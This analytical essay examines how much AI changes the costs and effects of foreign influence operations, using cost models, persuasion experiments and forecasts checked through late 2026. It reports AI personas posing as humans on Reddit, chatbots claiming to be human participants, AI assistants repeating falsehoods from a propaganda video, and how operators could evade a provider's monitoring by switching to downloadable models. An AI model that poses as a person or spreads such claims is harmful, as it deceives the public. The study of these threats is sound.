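The price of text is not one of the four factors in the product, so cheaper writing can raise the total only by changing one of them. Goldstein and colleagues worked out when machine-written text saves money. If a person can review five machine-written posts in the time it takes to write one, the machine is cheaper as long as more than one post in five is usable. In general, the machine is cheaper when the ratio of reviewing speed to writing speed exceeds 1 divided by the usable share.

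Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the costs in this rule. Press reports about Russian operators gave hourly pay of $1.41 to $9.53 and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, or about 44 cents a post. Running a language model cost about a cent a post. Because nobody knew how much faster reviewing a post would be than writing one, Musser tried values from two to ten times. On average, the model saved money once a quarter of its posts were usable.

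If reviewing a post is five times as fast as writing one and three-quarters of the generated posts are usable, a usable post costs about 13 cents, 70% less than one written by hand. Over a campaign of ten million tweets, that saves roughly $3 million. Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. Today's models write far more reliably than those of 2023, so an operator could now skip much of the reviewing and save almost the entire cost of writing by hand.

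Iran's operators sent 10.4 million tweets in the archive that Wang and colleagues studied, almost exactly the size of the campaign whose cost Musser estimated. If they had written every tweet by hand, AI would have saved them about $3 million over several years. But few of the tweets they sent each other got any likes, and cheaper tweets would presumably have done no better.

The money could matter more than the text if operators spent it on distribution. Chen and colleagues use a price of $50 per thousand showings for unskippable YouTube advertisements, so $3 million would buy 60 million showings. If each showing reached a different voter and 0.7% of those voters were moved, the advertisements would shift 420,000 votes. The most pessimistic expert's estimate of 0.05 percentage points would give 30,000. However, the Internet Research Agency's funder was already spending $12 million a year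 on Project Lakhta and could have bought those advertisements without AI, with the same risk of being caught.

Musser also points out that running a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing the content. That applies to Spamouflage, which had plenty of videos but had to keep replacing its accounts.

### Which limits AI moves

Poor English limited some operations. At CounterPunch, the GRU's better persona had 38% of its articles accepted, while the combined rate for both personas was 14% or less. An operator who used a chatbot to move from the lower rate to the higher one would get almost three times as many articles published from the same number of pitches. This estimate is based on one magazine and a vague count of rejections, but it is the largest gain that the record of fake authors supports.

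Operators also write to people other than editors. Goldstein and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. So even a model from before ChatGPT could get replies from officials about as often as students could. Such a model might help a foreign operator more than it would help students who grew up in the country and already know how to address its politicians.

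Operations rarely failed for lack of personas. Google closed 53,177 Spamouflage channels in 2022, and most had no subscribers. At Secondary Infektion's rate of one breakout per 2,500 items, 25,000 items would yield ten, but only if each new forgery were as likely as the last to get a politician's attention. Politicians and reporters have limited time and would probably become more suspicious after the first few.

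AI has changed the limit on conversation most, because one model can talk to thousands of people at once. Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to find those people. They spent about $200 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting users to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people said something to it. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and five cents for the model.

Offering people a dollar to talk to the chatbot lowered the total cost per conversation to $2.64, but only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw that advertisement (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would start about 1.1 million conversations and, by Chen and colleagues' estimate, win 57,000 votes.

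Chen and colleagues calculate that a chatbot wins a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot because they assumed that its effect would be as large outside the survey as in it, while the video would keep only 1% of its effect. If the video keeps the 14% that the median expert expected, it wins a vote for about $7. They acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's efficacy, because survey participants were more willing to engage than people who came through the advertisements.

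The same experiment offers the best evidence so far on what a false identity adds to an argument. Half of the chatbots said they were AI and half claimed to be human participants. Talking to either kind had a persuasive effect of 0.36 on a five-point scale, and the difference between them was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.033. Claiming to be human can therefore have added at most about a fifth of the effect. But these chatbots had no photograph, life story or year of previous posts. The participants had also already agreed to talk, whereas on social media a persona's main use may be to get a stranger to reply at all.

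Operations could last longer if they are harder to detect. Goldstein and colleagues expected varied text to remove the copied phrases that often exposed networks. Nobody on Reddit exposed the Zurich researchers' AI accounts in about four months of comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines how the model took on social identities in those comments to gain authority, something the copy-and-paste networks hardly attempted.

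Language models also create a new way to get caught, because the company that runs the model can read the prompts. This monitoring exposes operators more than it deters them. Musser estimated that a company would have to catch between 1% and 10% of outputs before AI was no longer worth using. Even then, an operator who could switch to a freely downloadable model 90% as good would lose less than $250,000 over ten million tweets.

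Lasting longer helps an account only if it is gaining followers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one set of Chinese operators who wrote plans for lasting "daily life" personas on Facebook, with backup accounts, advertisements and repeated testing of topics. Their comments blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, a complaint many Americans already had. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation itself. A second Chinese cluster posted cartoons about tariffs, and most of its posts drew little or no reaction.

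So AI directly helps least with audience, the factor that held back most of the older operations. Chatbots that repeat false claims may be an exception. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which it links to Russia. Someone who asked a chatbot about Talarico could have received the claim from a service they trusted, without following a fake account. The number of people who received such an answer is unknown, so the product can't yet include this route.

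### Whether the past cases are comparable

The base rates are useful only if AI-run operations resemble the older ones in relevant ways. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) gives reasons to think they do. It argues that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume, so additional false stories would compete for the same attention. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very little of them, and most of the consumption came from a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions.

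They add that AI can improve reliable news too. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. They also say the bottleneck is still the cost of reaching people, not of creating material.

That last point fits nearly everything in the record, but the other two fit fabricated personas less well. Most of what influence operations post is ordinary opinion, and there is plenty of demand for opinions that readers already hold. An operation also doesn't need to outweigh the news to matter, since a few thousand votes can decide a close election. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies. In a footnote, they set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots could pose as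 people, form relationships with many users and then feed them misinformation.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues base their argument on that possibility in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Such agents could join a community, stay for months and appear to agree independently. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think, so a false consensus might sway them even if no single argument did.

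Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's concentrated audience as an example of how cost, pace and limited repeated testing constrain operations run by people. If they are right, we can learn little from the 2016 record about what AI swarms could do. But a shortage of staff doesn't explain the concentration well. The agency's tweets spread mostly through retweets, so ten times as many tweets would probably have reached much the same people. AI agents could break this pattern by seeking out undecided voters and replying to them instead of waiting for someone to share a post, but those voters would still have to answer.

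Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run millions of small tests and keep whatever works, which should improve results an operator can observe quickly, such as clicks. The Internet Research Agency already did this slowly when it replaced Kermit the Frog with Jesus. Persuasion is much harder to test. To distinguish a message that sways 0.7% of voters from one that sways nobody, an operator would have to learn how roughly 80,000 people in each test group voted, and votes are secret. A swarm would therefore get better at attracting attention long before it could tell whether it was changing votes.

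There is little direct evidence on false consensus. Dash and colleagues found only a tiny effect on people's estimates of public agreement, but their participants read for only a few minutes. That is a weak substitute for months in a community, and nobody has tested exposure that long.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional, and the swarms are still mostly a prospect. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, distinguishes swarms from coordinated personas that people direct, and says nobody has yet proven that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. People directed the operations OpenAI has exposed, so the base rates are a fair guide to operations of that kind. For swarms there is no base rate, only the Reddit experiment, which had an unusually favourable setting.

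The comparison leaves out some harms. The Chinese operator whose reports OpenAI read described dozens of tactics, including false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed and messages from fake American officials to frighten critics. A formula for changed votes doesn't include a dissident who stops posting. Inexpensive, varied abuse from thousands of accounts could silence more people without persuading anyone, and this would barely change an operation's rating on the Breakout Scale.

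### Forecasts and what followed

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues listed seven ways language models might change influence operations. They said their projections were not explicit forecasts, but the list is specific enough to check against what happened by late 2026.

| Expected change | What followed |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Little sign of it; most of the exposed sponsors are Russian, Chinese or Iranian, as before |
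| Hired firms become more important | Firms are active, but they already were; one of OpenAI's Chinese cases probably involved a private company working for provincial governments |
| Campaigns grow in scale | Yes; DCWeekly's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level and Operation Overload's almost quadrupled |
| Existing methods become cheaper | Yes, especially translation, batches of comments and office reports |
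| New tactics appear, such as one-to-one chat | Fraudsters and researchers have used it; propagandists have used it little |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | Better English, but no measured gain in persuasion |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Mixed; reworded posts escape text detectors, but AI companies can read prompts |

The expectations about production came true, but those about audiences mostly did not. Goldstein and colleagues also suggested that propagandists might manipulate chatbots into spreading their claims, which is close to what happened with the Talarico video. They expected AI to end risky shortcuts such as plagiarism and the use of unwitting freelancers, but the operators of the Burke Institute and Dark Clark were still using them in 2026.

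Press forecasts were bolder and harder to check. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) predicted a "near-certain rise in misinformation" and cited estimates that AI would soon produce 99% or more of all information on the internet. It gave no date for "soon", and AI's share of what is online is a poor guide to its share of what people read.

The sceptics' forecast has been more accurate so far. Simon, Altay and Mercier expected modest effects at best, and few of the operations OpenAI tracks rise above Category Two. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive, and the tailored replies on Reddit did barely better than the others. Their footnote has held up worst, since within about two years researchers had run AI personas that argued with strangers and scammers had built a flirtatious AI receptionist that worked around the clock. In *Generative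 AI and elections*, Simon and Altay still called the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence".

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had also expected 2024 to be the "first AI election" in the United States, with many deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud. The year's largest upset came in Romania instead, and there was little public evidence that AI had caused it.

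Later warnings concerned the American midterms of November 2026. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in October that officials feared all three countries would use AI to plan large campaigns against the vote, but that it was unclear whether they were already doing so. Checking whether the warning was right will require surveys matched to what voters saw, and the survey of this kind for 2016 appeared more than six years after the election.
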